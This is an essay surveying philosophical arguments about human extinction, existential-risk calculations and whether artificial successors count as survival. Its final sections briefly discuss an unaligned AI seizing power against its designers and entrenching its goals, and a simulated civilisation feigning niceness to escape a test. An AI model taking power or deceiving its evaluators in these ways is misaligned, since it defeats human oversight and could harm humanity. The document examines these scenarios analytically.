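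If humanity is valuable in this way, we have a reason to preserve it that doesn't depend on how many people could live in the future, and a reason to refuse a trade that would increase expected value, such as replacing humanity with happier artificial minds. But as Mogensen pointed out, this reason covers only descendants who resemble us. It might even count against improving ourselves. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) considered whether Cohen's view gives us a new reason to object to human enhancement.

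Mogensen doubts that conservatism supports survival as strongly as it seems to. Cohen didn't want to preserve everything of some value, and he excluded unjust social arrangements. If the future would contain so much suffering that a total utilitarian would prefer extinction, that is good evidence that humanity is not valuable on the whole, and conservatism would then give no reason to keep it going. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended.

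We also destroy many things that conservatives want to keep. Over the last 500 years, extinction rates for mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have been at least as high as in the five mass extinctions. Someone who values species and ecosystems for their own sake could therefore regard humanity mainly as a threat to them. This objection would be weaker if our descendants learned to leave other species alone, so even for a conservative the case for survival depends on how humanity behaves.

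### Projects that need successors

Samuel Scheffler argued in his Tanner Lectures, published as *Death and the Afterlife*, that our lives depend on humanity's future more than we realise. By "afterlife" he meant the life of humanity after one's death. He based his argument on two scenarios, which Boston Review describes in its review of the book, also titled *Death and the Afterlife*. In one, you live a normal lifespan, but thirty days after your death an asteroid destroys the Earth. In the other, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody has given birth for more than 25 years and humanity is slowly dying out.

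You don't die early in either scenario, and in the second nobody does. Scheffler still expected many of us to lose confidence in the point of much of what we do. By contrast, few people despair at the fact that everyone now alive will be dead within a century or so. He concluded that, in one specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own, because we would find it harder to value anything else if humanity were not going to survive.

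Scheffler thought this was more than a fact about our psychology. If humanity were about to end and an all-powerful being offered either to restore its future or to give us a drug that made us falsely believe in one, most of us would think the drug a poor substitute. This suggests that our activities need an actual future, not just our belief in one. In one of the University of Oxford's *2015 Uehiro Lectures* (2015), Scheffler connected our reasons to care about later generations with a conservative disposition to preserve and sustain what we already value, and compared this with Cohen's conservatism.

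The *Boston Review* critic objected to Scheffler's claim about what matters more, arguing that we couldn't value anything without the Big Bang either, but that doesn't mean it matters more to us than our friends do. Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, thought Scheffler had found a self-regarding reason to want successors. The critic added that such a reason might extend only a few generations, since someone who needs people to continue their work for 200 years may have no similar need for people in a million years.

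The critic also argued that the kind of future humanity has matters. Our efforts would hardly seem more worthwhile if that future consisted of Mafia-like families fighting across the galaxy, or of people who only took part in reality shows. Scheffler himself described the background to our values as a "thriving, ongoing enterprise". A medical researcher may need successors who care about curing disease, and a composer may need successors who listen to music.

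Handfield, in *A good exit*, expressed this idea with a simple formula. The wellbeing of a generation is

w = p + s,

where p stands for private goods that it produces and enjoys itself, and s for shared goods that it gets when later generations continue its projects. Suppose our generation has private goods of 4. If the next generation carries on our science and our institutions, s might be +1, and our wellbeing is 5. If it destroys our art and commits terrible injustices, s might be −1, and our wellbeing is 3. It would then be better for us if that generation never existed, even if its own members were happy.

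Handfield thought such a sharp break between generations unlikely. He also thought that people whose practices we found hateful might not count as our cultural descendants. Shared goods depend on cultural continuity, not biology. An unrelated alien species that happened to make the same discoveries would add nothing to our wellbeing. Descendants who had given up everything we care about might add nothing either, even if they shared our DNA.

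Reasons of this kind also don't grow in proportion to the size of the future. Handfield assumed that our projects need to continue for a long but finite time, and he pointed out that some generation must be the last. Suppose imminent extinction would deprive each of eight billion people of one unit of wellbeing through the failure of their projects. Reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point would save 80 units in expectation, equivalent to 16 lives with 5 units of wellbeing each. On Bostrom's lowest estimate, the same reduction would be worth a hundred million lives. Scheffler's argument can make survival very important to us, but without the overwhelming priority that comes from multiplying by 10¹⁶ or more future lives.

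### The final value of humanity

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argued that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the right response to that value. His argument was meant to give a moral reason to keep humanity going that doesn't rely on adding happy lives. He defended the idea that such additions can be neutral, so he couldn't appeal to Bostrom's numbers.

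Frick relied on a distinction between valuable things that we try to produce more of and those whose existing examples we try to protect. Someone who loves a language wants it to survive, but need not want as many languages as possible. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard pointed out to Frick that we don't want everything we value to last, since we don't want a concert to go on for ever. Frick suggested that we cherish things that can last and savour things that can't.

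Frick's account explains why many people want humanity to continue but don't want to maximise its population. In the worked case, his reason for survival would apply equally if the future contained a billion people instead of a trillion. But Mogensen doubts that the account can show survival to be better overall. If adding happy lives is neutral and can cancel out good things, adding them might cancel out humanity's final value too.

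Mogensen reads Frick as holding that humanity has final value because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. Frick may therefore come closer than Cohen or Scheffler to valuing survival whatever our descendants' values are, because a nation of tyrants still has the capacity for ethical thought. But Fanciullo (2024) reports in *Why prevent human extinction?* that Frick wanted humanity to survive "in a flourishing state" and not just to struggle on. Frick also thought that lives not worth living would presumably outweigh or cancel the reason for humanity to survive.

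Frick's argument leaves open much of what the survival-first view needs to settle. He took no position on how weighty these reasons are or on exactly what they are reasons to do. Finneron-Burns (2024), in *‘Humanity’*, notes that Frick also gave no positive account of what the survival of humanity consists in. If humanity's value lies in certain capacities, successors without those capacities would not preserve that value, however long they lasted.

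Handfield questioned whether lasting longer is good in itself. He imagined two species, one with the population of New York that exists only briefly, and another with the population of Swindon, a much smaller English town, that exists for far longer. The same number of people live in each history, and every life in one has an equally good counterpart in the other. He saw no reason to prefer the longer history, though someone who cherishes humanity might prefer it. He admitted that it is hard to argue about intrinsic value without begging the question.

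Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard offered another reason. They argued that if we let humanity end, we would wrong earlier people who made grave sacrifices for future generations, because those sacrifices would then not have been worthwhile. This argument also depends on what the future is like, since Kaczmarek and Beard specified that future people must have lives worth living. People who died to end slavery would have little reason to be grateful for descendants who brought it back.

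### Fanciullo's objection

Fanciullo argued that we cannot use any of these extra reasons to determine when survival is better than extinction. He contrasted them with the simpler view that, apart from its effects on people already alive, extinction is bad only because it prevents good future lives. To exclude the harm of early death, he imagined a gradual extinction in which people stop being born.

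If everyone in the future would be miserable, extinction is clearly better than survival. Fanciullo thought nearly everyone would prefer survival if every future life would be barely worth living, though he acknowledged that critical-level theorists might not. If extinction is also better when every future life would fall just short of being worth living, then survival must stop being better at some point as a trillion lives at welfare +1 are changed to −1 one at a time. Fanciullo asked where that point lies.

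On the simple view, survival stops being better than extinction when total welfare reaches zero, after 500 billion changes. If humanity's existence has an extra value of ten billion, survival remains better for another five billion changes, because each change lowers the total by 2. If the extra value is a hundred billion, it remains better for another 50 billion. Fanciullo objected that we have no basis for choosing the extra value, so any answer looks arbitrary.

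A defender could reply that humanity has this extra value only while total welfare is not negative. Frick's and Scheffler's remarks about flourishing suggest something like this. Fanciullo answered that the extra value would then make almost no difference, because survival would stop being better just one life later than on the simple view.

That shows that the two views nearly always agree on *whether* survival is better, but they can still disagree enormously about *how much* better. If total welfare is 10 and humanity's extra value is a million, survival is worth 1,000,010 more than extinction. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is then worth about 10,000 units instead of 0.1. An awkward feature of the conditional version is that once total welfare reaches zero, making one more life slightly worse removes the whole million.

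Another reply is that some futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Parfit thought that neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, yet one more good paper would not have made Einstein the greater. Similarly, a future with slightly negative welfare might not be precisely comparable with extinction. Fanciullo thought this reply coherent, but said it only moves the problem. As the lives get worse, survival must at some point become definitely worse than extinction, and we still have no principled way of finding that point.

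He conceded that he had not shown these views to be false, because there may be a correct boundary that we can't see. His objection that they are arbitrary also applies to almost any view that recognises more than one kind of value. Nobody knows exactly how much knowledge is worth an hour of pain, but few people conclude that knowledge has no value of its own. Even the simple view needs a zero point for a life worth living and a weight for suffering relative to happiness. Changing that weight from one to three reversed one of the earlier estimates of the future's value.

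The objection is more damaging to someone who wants these reasons to support the survival-first view. That view requires survival to matter far more than improving values, but Frick deliberately didn't say how much weight humanity's final value should get. If the weight is small, ordinary improvements in welfare could easily matter more. If it is large, we might have to keep humanity going through great misery, which Frick and Scheffler plainly didn't want.

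## Doubts about the calculation, 2020–2024

Frick and Scheffler gave reasons for survival that don't depend on how many people will live in the future, but survival can outweigh almost everything else only if the future is vast. In the early 2020s, several writers accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that adding happy lives makes the world better, but objected to how Bostrom had multiplied a small reduction in risk by all the lives the future could hold.

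### A danger that returns every century

Avoiding extinction once doesn't guarantee a long future, because a civilisation that gets through this century will face new dangers in the next. David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, explored the consequences with a model he took from Toby Ord. Each century that humanity completes is worth v, and each century has the same risk r of extinction. The chance of completing the next i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

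v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth 4v if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 999v if it is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks as they are. The chance of getting through the century rises by f × r. If we get through, we gain this century and the same uncertain future as before, which together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The gain is therefore

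fr × v/r = fv.

Halving this century's risk adds the same value whether the risk is high or low. If v is the value of one century, halving a 20 per cent risk gives us an extra 10 per cent chance of a future worth 5v, while halving a 2 per cent risk gives us an extra 1 per cent chance of a future worth 50v. Both add 0.5v. Even removing all of this century's risk adds no more than v.

That is still a lot, since a century with ten billion people alive contains 10¹² years of life. But most projects would reduce the risk only slightly. Cutting it by a trillionth of its present level would be worth about one year of life, and Thorstad pointed out that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

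Halving a large risk is probably harder than halving a small one, so it may be fairer to compare cuts of the same size. On that comparison, arguing that humanity is in great and lasting danger does even more to weaken the case for reducing it. Lowering this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points adds 0.5v when the risk is 0.2 per cent per century, but only 0.005v when it is 20 per cent.

Other changes to the model help the argument less than one might expect. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth adds 0.5v instead of 0.1v. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut adds 4.5v. Such growth produces huge figures only when the risk is low. At 0.2 per cent per century, the same proportional cut adds almost 50,000v under squared growth. Assuming that our actions reduce risk for ever doesn't help much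 either. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in every century to come would add about 0.56v.

### If the danger is temporary

Ord thinks the danger is high now but will fall if we survive the next few centuries. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. This belief in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils" greatly changes the result of the expected-value calculation.

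Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in each later one. If we get through this century, the future is worth v + 9,999v = 10,000v. Halving the present risk raises the chance of that future by 10 percentage points and so adds 1,000v, compared with 0.5v if the risk stays at 20 per cent in every later century.

The dangerous period must also be short. The table shows what Thorstad's formula gives for halving this century's 20 per cent risk, depending on how long the danger lasts before it falls.

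| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% per century | Later risk 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 10v | 100v | 1,000v |
| 2 centuries | 8v | 80v | 800v |
| 10 centuries | 1.8v | 14v | 135v |
| 20 centuries | 0.6v | 1.9v | 15v |
| 50 centuries | 0.5v | 0.5v | 0.5v |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long, happy life will follow, spending heavily on safety makes sense. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway, and should try to enjoy the time left.

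The model is about extinction, but its assumptions about future risk also change the expected gain from improving humanity's values. Suppose a reform would make every future century 1 per cent better, and let v be the value of one century. If the risk of extinction stays at 20 per cent per century, the reform adds 0.04v, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds 0.05v. If the danger ends after this century, the reform adds 80v and the cut adds 100v. Both gains are 2,000 times as large, so the ratio between them is the same.

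The comparison shifts towards survival if the reform is temporary. Under constant danger, a 1 per cent improvement that lasts ten centuries adds about 0.036v, nearly as much as a permanent one, because humanity would probably not survive much longer than ten centuries. If the danger ends after this century, the same improvement adds only 0.08v, while the cut in risk adds 100v. Someone who accepts Ord's view and doubts that values last therefore has a strong case for putting survival first.

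### What would show that the danger will fall

A fall from 20 to 0.01 per cent is a two-thousandfold reduction. Many people who think the risk is high blame powerful new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful. Thorstad examined three reasons to expect a fall anyway and found none strong enough.

Ord hopes that humanity will reduce the risk of catastrophe by becoming wiser, acquiring virtues such as patience, prudence and unity as a person does on growing up. But some countries already have more than 5 per cent of the world's population, so uniting the world would give their governments at most 20 times as many people to protect. In Thorstad's view, it would therefore make reducing the risk at most 20 times as important to them. More patient institutions might help, but voters may reject a government that is much more patient than they are. To show that growing wisdom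 will make humanity safe enough, Ord would need evidence that better attitudes had already cut the risk many times over, and that the cuts had survived changes of government.

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an economic reason to expect the risk to rise for a while and then fall towards zero. In his model, as people get richer, they benefit less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources optimally spends more and more on safety. Thorstad considered this one of the best arguments available, but he doubted that consumption creates the risk. Engineered diseases and dangerous AI come from technology, and research into safety can create dangers of its own. For example, a system that can push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. Societies may also spend too little on safety, since each country pays the full cost of its own efforts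 and gets only part of the benefit. To confirm Aschenbrenner's prediction, we would need to see defences improving faster than threats, and governments paying for them.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these are a tiny part of the danger. Ord puts the risk from all natural causes over the next century at one in ten thousand, so removing it would leave more than 99.9 per cent of the total risk he estimates. A colony on Mars might not be safe from an engineered disease or a hostile AI that had overcome everyone on Earth. Colonies around other stars might have years of warning, but we are unlikely to have them for many millennia. The argument that settling space would make humanity much safer would need evidence that self-sufficient colonies far enough away to escape such threats were possible soon.

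Thorstad set aside the suggestion that advanced AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single power. This is a serious omission, because such a power might be able to prevent later catastrophes. But it might also make its own values permanent (lock-in), so it would matter a great deal what those values were.

These doubts also don't justify ignoring Ord's hypothesis. Suppose we give a 1 per cent probability to the danger falling to 0.01 per cent after this century, and 99 per cent to it staying constant. Halving the present risk is then worth about 10.5v, 21 times as much as under constant danger alone, and nearly all of that value comes from the hypothesis we consider very unlikely.

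### Errors in published estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad recalculated several well-known figures. He began with Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by 10⁻⁸ would be worth a hundred million lives. The claim assumes a future of a billion years. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million in each of ten million centuries. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 20 per cent that many pessimists accept for this century.

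The apparently tiny reduction therefore requires an extraordinary achievement, and most of it is beyond our control. If our century has a one-in-ten risk, the next 100,000 centuries must have no risk at all for the average to be one in a million per century. This criticism is much weaker if the danger is temporary. If later centuries are almost perfectly safe, a similarly small cut in the present risk could raise the chance of a billion-year future by 10⁻⁸.

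Thorstad also objected to estimates that include one danger and omit the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had assessed a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its level. They assumed that, without such a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. On their highest estimate of the risk, 2 per cent per century, the programme would save a year of life for 12.5 cents.

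If other dangers bring the total risk to 20 per cent per century, humanity will probably not survive through most of those million years, and the cost rises to $50 per year of life. It rises to $250 if the programme reduces biological risk only in the present century. Thorstad's benchmark for the best work in global health was about $100, so a programme that had looked nearly a thousand times better now looks worse. A lower estimate of biological risk from Millett and Snyder-Beattie raises the cost to at least $60,000. If the total risk is 1 per cent per century, however, the highest estimate of biological risk makes the programme cheaper than the benchmark again.

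### How many people there will be

The last of the three errors Thorstad identifies is assuming that the population will be as large as the available resources allow. People in rich countries could afford to raise far more children than they do. Women worldwide had more than five children on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3. In many countries the average is well below the two or so needed to keep the population stable. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the global average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

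If there are only 30 billion future lives, Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in existential risk would save 300 lives in expectation instead of a hundred million. The 30 billion estimate is very uncertain because it depends on birth rates over many centuries. Groups that prefer large families might come to dominate, or technology might make raising children much easier. Thorstad replied that birth rates are falling quickly even in the groups with the most children, and that washing machines and disposable nappies haven't stopped the decline so far. Still, even a rise in fertility too small to fill the galaxy could make the estimate much too low.

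The size of the future therefore depends partly on what future people want. Birth rates respond to religion, women's opportunities and ideas about what a family should be. A civilisation could survive for a million years, flourish, and never approach Bostrom's numbers because few of its members wanted children. For a total utilitarian who wants a population that large, persuading people to have larger families might do more good than preventing extinction. Digital minds designed to value expansion would be more likely to fill the available space, which makes it more important to know whether such minds count as our lineage.

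In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), Alexandrie and Eden used standard population models to challenge the claim that someone who cares equally about present and future generations should make preventing extinction their top priority. They found that other work can have lasting benefits large enough to make it at least as cost-effective. A version titled *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* appeared in the book *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025.

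Alexandrie and Eden concluded that the usual argument for preventing extinction works only if the population would recover at least partly from a catastrophe that leaves survivors. If a disaster kills 10 per cent of people and the survivors' descendants soon return to the old numbers, the loss is temporary and small compared with extinction. But if each couple has as many children as it would have had anyway, the population stays 10 per cent smaller for as long as humanity lasts. The disaster then removes a tenth of all future lives, so preventing it is a tenth as valuable as preventing extinction. It could still deserve priority, because it could easily be more than ten times as likely as extinction, or ten times as easy to prevent.

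Parfit's comparison of the two wars also depends on recovery. If the population stayed at 1 per cent of its old size after the first war, the difference between peace and that war would be greater than the difference between the two wars. A crowded world might recover fully because the deaths would leave more land and work for the survivors, while a world with low birth rates and plenty of room might not.

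### What follows when we avert a disaster

Vasco Grilo's objection would apply even if a vast future were possible. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, he began with a calculation he thought many people in effective altruism accepted, as he once had. If one dollar lowers the risk by 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ and the expected value of the future is 1.4 × 10⁵² lives, each dollar saves about 3 × 10³⁹ lives in expectation.

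Grilo argued that this result depends on which futures become more likely when a disaster is prevented. The worst futures become less likely, but those that replace them may be only slightly better. In an extreme case, the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049. He compared this to a pen that disappears from your desk while you are away for ten minutes. The pen is probably somewhere in the house, and you wouldn't assume that it was equally likely to be anywhere within the 180 million kilometres it could have travelled at the speed of light.

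Suppose we avoid extinction this century, but in 99 per cent of cases another disaster ends humanity after one century worth v. In the other 1 per cent, the future is worth 10,000v. The average is then about 101v, roughly a hundredth of what it would be if survival always led to the long future, but nearly all of it still comes from the 1 per cent. To show that the best futures hardly matter, Grilo needs their probability to fall at least as fast as their value rises. He illustrated this with an exponentially falling curve, which he offered as his starting expectation rather than a measurement.

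The probability may not always move to such nearby futures. If we deflect an asteroid, we get the world we would have had without it, not one in which it hits us a year later. Similarly, the young woman in Mogensen's example would have had the rest of her life if the bus had missed her. The world without the asteroid might be much better than extinction or only a little better. Grilo's objection is strongest for dangers whose causes remain, such as war between hostile governments that have narrowly avoided one and still have their weapons.

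### Giving the worst futures more weight

All these calculations use expected value. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, questioned that approach in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022). His example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one reserve she is certain to see 49 new species, and at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 species, but choosing the first seems rational.

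To allow for such choices, Pettigrew used a theory developed by Lara Buchak. Her method starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by an adjusted chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person might square the chance. Sheila's even chance of seeing 100 species then counts as 0.25, so the second reserve is worth 25 to her and she prefers the first, where she is certain to see 49.

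Apply this to a future worth −100 with a probability of 10 per cent, 0 with 70 per cent and +100 with 20 per cent. Its expected value is −10 + 0 + 20 = +10. The chance of getting at least 0 is 0.9, and the chance of getting +100 is 0.2. The risk-weighted value is therefore

−100 + (0.9² × 100) + (0.2² × 100) = −100 + 81 + 4 = −15.

Extinction, valued at 0, ranks higher, even though the good future is twice as likely as the bad one. Pettigrew used a milder adjustment, raising the chances to the power of 1.5 instead of squaring them, which still gives about −5.7 in this case.

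In Pettigrew's own model, a long, happy future is a thousand times as likely as a long, miserable one. He gave a billion years of great happiness a probability of one in a million, and a billion years of misery, as bad as the happiness was good, one in a billion. He put the chance of extinction within a century at one in a thousand and assigned nearly all the remaining probability to mediocre futures. He then compared donating to a charity that tries to secure a long, happy future, donating to one that works for a painless end to humanity, and doing nothing. Expected value favours the first charity, but his cautious rule favours the second.

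The reversal happens because a cautious person gives an unlikely benefit far less weight and an unlikely harm somewhat more. Raising one in a million to the power of 1.5 gives one in a billion, so the happy future loses 99.9 per cent of its weight. The miserable future's weight rises from one in a billion to 1.5 in a billion. Pettigrew's result therefore depends on the happy future being extremely unlikely. If the happy future had a 20 per cent chance and the miserable future were still a thousand times less likely, their weights would be about 0.09 and 0.0003, and survival would be far better than extinction.

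Pettigrew argued that even people who like taking risks should choose cautiously on humanity's behalf. He imagined a climber deciding for a roped party of eight whether to attempt a dangerous slope. Three would rather go down, and Pettigrew thought the leader should choose that, because when a choice could seriously harm others, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. He applied the same reasoning to humanity, since most people now alive are averse to risk.

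These papers do not recommend extinction. In the first, Pettigrew said he had found no flaw in the argument but hoped there was one. He presented it as a challenge to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future and improve the lives in it. He wrote that an argument so similar in form "casts doubt on" the longtermist case. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), he said he was agnostic about what to conclude. He expected many readers to take the argument as a reason to reject either the longtermist's theory of value or the idea that we should judge actions by their results.

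He also considered giving humanity's existence a value of its own, so that even a miserable future would have something in its favour. He rejected this because he thought humanity is valuable for what it can do, such as making art or caring for others, and people in the miserable future never do these things. He didn't think past generations' hopes settled the matter either, since he thought they wanted humanity to continue in a way they would have considered good.

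Another reply is that following Buchak's theory is irrational. Suppose Sheila faces a second choice, between seeing 49 species for certain and taking a gamble in which she sees 100 if the first gamble would have given her none, and none otherwise. If she plays safe both times she sees 98, but taking both gambles guarantees 100. Pettigrew answered that if Sheila knew about both choices in advance, she would plan for them together and take the gambles. If she didn't know, he saw nothing troubling in her choices.

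Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, disputed each stage of Pettigrew's argument. They thought a duty not to expose people to serious danger without their consent would explain the intuition about the climber more naturally than giving extra weight to cautious attitudes, though they did not claim that such a duty exists. They also pointed out that our choices affect who will exist and how cautious those people will be. If one policy would produce a cautious population and another a daring one, we can't simply consult the attitudes of everyone affected before choosing.

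Their most practical objection was that even a very cautious person shouldn't work for extinction. Any probability we can take away from a miserable future is better moved to a good future than to extinction. Trying to end humanity could also make misery more likely. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, and the violent alternatives, such as war or engineered disease, might leave survivors in a much worse world.

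In the example above, moving the whole 10 per cent probability from −100 to 0 raises the risk-weighted value by 19, from −15 to +4, but raises expected value by only 10. Risk aversion therefore makes it more important to prevent terrible futures, whether or not it also makes survival a bad gamble. Risk aversion supports the value-focused view more directly than it supports extinction.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also found a strange consequence for the option to stop. Suppose civilisations on two planets, ours and another, will share the same fate: a 70 per cent chance of utopia (+100 each) or a 30 per cent chance of dystopia (−100 each). A cautious person who squares the chances gives one such planet a value of −2 and would rather it were empty. If humanity ends itself now, the other planet still takes the gamble, so the total is −2. If humanity waits, it will still end itself, but it has an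 even chance of first preventing the other civilisation from arising. Waiting lowers the total to −15.5, because the new middling outcome reduces the weight on utopia more than the weight on dystopia. Someone who thinks both civilisations are bad gambles would therefore refuse to wait for a chance to stop one of them. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh left open whether this is a good enough reason to abandon the theory.

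### Tiny chances of enormous value

Even someone who accepts expected value for ordinary choices may hesitate when the chances are as small as Bostrom's billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that this problem is hard to avoid without creating another.

In a thought experiment, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years, which works with a probability of 99.9 per cent. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. But after 50,000 trades, the person has exchanged a certain year for a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of an unimaginably long life, and will almost certainly die without gaining any time.

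There are three ways to respond. One is to accept that every trade of slightly more risk for a much larger prize is an improvement, and that a series of improvements always leads to something better. We must then give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that imply this reckless. Another is to hold that some trade is not an improvement, however great the prize. We may then refuse an unlimited gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, and they call such theories timid. The third is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. All three are uncomfortable, so the fact that Bostrom's calculation seems reckless doesn't prove it wrong.

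Many real decisions involve less extreme odds. Grilo used an estimate that a million dollars lowers the risk by about one in five million, which is small but within the range people normally take seriously. A timid theory might still favour such spending, but it would limit how much better a future of 10⁵² lives could be than one of 10¹⁶, so Bostrom's largest figures would add little to the argument.

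Recklessness, which means following expected value even when the probabilities are tiny, doesn't reliably favour survival either. Suppose survival would normally bring 10¹⁶ lives. A project that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point then adds 10¹⁴ lives in expectation. Another project has only a 10⁻²⁰ chance of persuading our descendants to create 10⁵² happy minds instead, but if they are nearly certain to survive, it adds about 10³² lives in expectation. A reckless person should choose the second project, which works entirely by changing what the survivors want.

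## Would artificial successors count as survival? 1988–2026

The 10⁵² lives in Bostrom's largest estimate belong to minds running on computers. If those minds were copies of people, like Mogensen's emulated minds, many of us would accept them as humanity's descendants. Their status is less clear if engineers designed them from scratch, or if they killed the people who made them. The survival-first view is incomplete until that status is settled, because the same machine takeover could count as humanity's survival or as the disaster we should try hardest to prevent.

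In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the prospect of artificial successors. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, and he thought of them as the children of our minds, who would inherit our culture but not our genes. They would eventually go their own way while humanity faded out. He also described how a person might join them. A robot surgeon would replace a conscious patient's brain with a computer simulation, one thin layer at a time, until the whole mind ran on a machine.

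Comparing robots to children makes it natural to wish them well, but it doesn't show that what they do will be worth anything, since a child who becomes a torturer is still a descendant.

### The case for stepping aside

Derek Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that replacing ourselves might be the right thing to do. He assumed that we will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, emotion and creativity, and that we could fairly easily leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and prejudice. Evolution shaped our bodies and minds for survival rather than wellbeing, and he saw no need to pass on its mistakes.

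Shiller started from a view most people accept, that it would be wrong to gain a little for ourselves if future generations lost far more, even if our choice also changed which people were born. He argued that anyone who believes this should also believe that we ought to make future generations much better off when we would give up comparatively little, whoever those future beings turn out to be. We normally distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them by asking how they would otherwise have fared. But if our choice determines who exists, no particular person would otherwise have fared better or worse, and we are choosing between a group with good lives and a different group with better ones.

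Suppose the Earth's resources could support either 10 billion humans at welfare level 5 or 100 billion artificial beings at level 8. Total welfare would be 50 billion in the first case and 800 billion in the second. Shiller concluded that once we can create such beings, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the Earth's resources to them.

He ruled out force and suicide. Each generation could have fewer human children than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial successors for company. He left open whether this would be a duty or just the decent thing to do, and accepted that people might still have a right to natural children.

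Some readers will feel that a good life needs weakness and struggle. Shiller agreed that obstacles can make a life better, but he thought it very unlikely that evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery. He added that designers could give artificial beings whatever obstacles were worth having. He expected perfecting human beings to be harder than starting afresh, because our bodies are hard to repair and need a lot of food and space. He answered those who value human beings for the diversity they add to the world by arguing that artificial beings could be far more varied than we are, and that a few small human communities could remain.

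That last concession removes most of the case for extinction. If humans kept 1 per cent of the resources in the example above, 100 million of them would live alongside 99 billion artificial beings, and total welfare would be 792.5 billion instead of 800 billion, a loss of less than 1 per cent. Keeping humanity would also provide some protection if the artificial beings turned out not to be conscious, because the humans would then have the only welfare left.

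Shiller himself said readers could treat his argument as a *reductio*, taking its conclusion as a reason to reject one of the assumptions. He thought it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether artificial minds were conscious. But someone who relies on that doubt has no answer to the moral question if the doubt is ever resolved.

His argument also works only if we can choose what our successors are like. An AI that took power against its designers' wishes would have whatever character its training happened to produce, and Shiller's argument gives no reason to think its future would be good.

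### Which machines would make good successors

In 2018 Paul Christiano took up this less controlled case, asking when an unaligned AI would still be morally valuable. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what people want. He already thought that transferring decisions from people to machines could shape the very long run. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he said that bungling this transfer was the easiest way, apart from extinction, to change civilisation permanently, because beings that want something can entrench themselves.

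Christiano separated two questions that are easy to confuse: whether an AI is a moral patient, a being whose harm or benefit matters morally, and whether we should be happy for it to get what it wants. An AI might deserve our consideration because it can suffer, yet still want to fill the universe with something worthless.

He thought people who welcome any AI successor were picturing something like a child, and wrote that it would be just as accurate to picture a corporation. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the universe maximising profit, or some leftover version of profit that no longer served any purpose. He claimed only that the value of such a future was far from obvious.

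In the discussion that followed, another participant suggested studying consciousness to find out how much good and bad experience different futures would contain. Christiano replied that an AI's preferences seemed far more important than its experiences. He thought that if we aren't happy for an AI to get what it wants, we shouldn't expect much valuable experience to result, because nobody would be trying to create it.

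To show that an unaligned AI could be a good successor, he proposed a deliberately implausible way of building one. We would simulate an Earth-like planet and let evolution run until a civilisation appeared. Shortly before it reached our level of technology, we would find out whether it was "nice" and, if so, show it the real world and give it control. That civilisation might do better than we would. Its members would run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than us, so they wouldn't be hopelessly slower than any AI they later built.

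Christiano used "nice" to mean roughly that the simulated people would do the same for others. If they faced a risk of extinction, they would hand control to a suitable civilisation in a simulation of their own. He compared this with the golden rule. We might be living in such a simulation, and if every civilisation followed the policy, somebody decent would be more likely to inherit each one's world.

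The test would be hard to carry out. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary on Christiano's proposal, points out that a simulated civilisation might pretend to be nice in order to escape. Its history could also contain a lot of real pain, since its people would have evolved much as we did. The commentary adds that niceness is hard to define even between humans.

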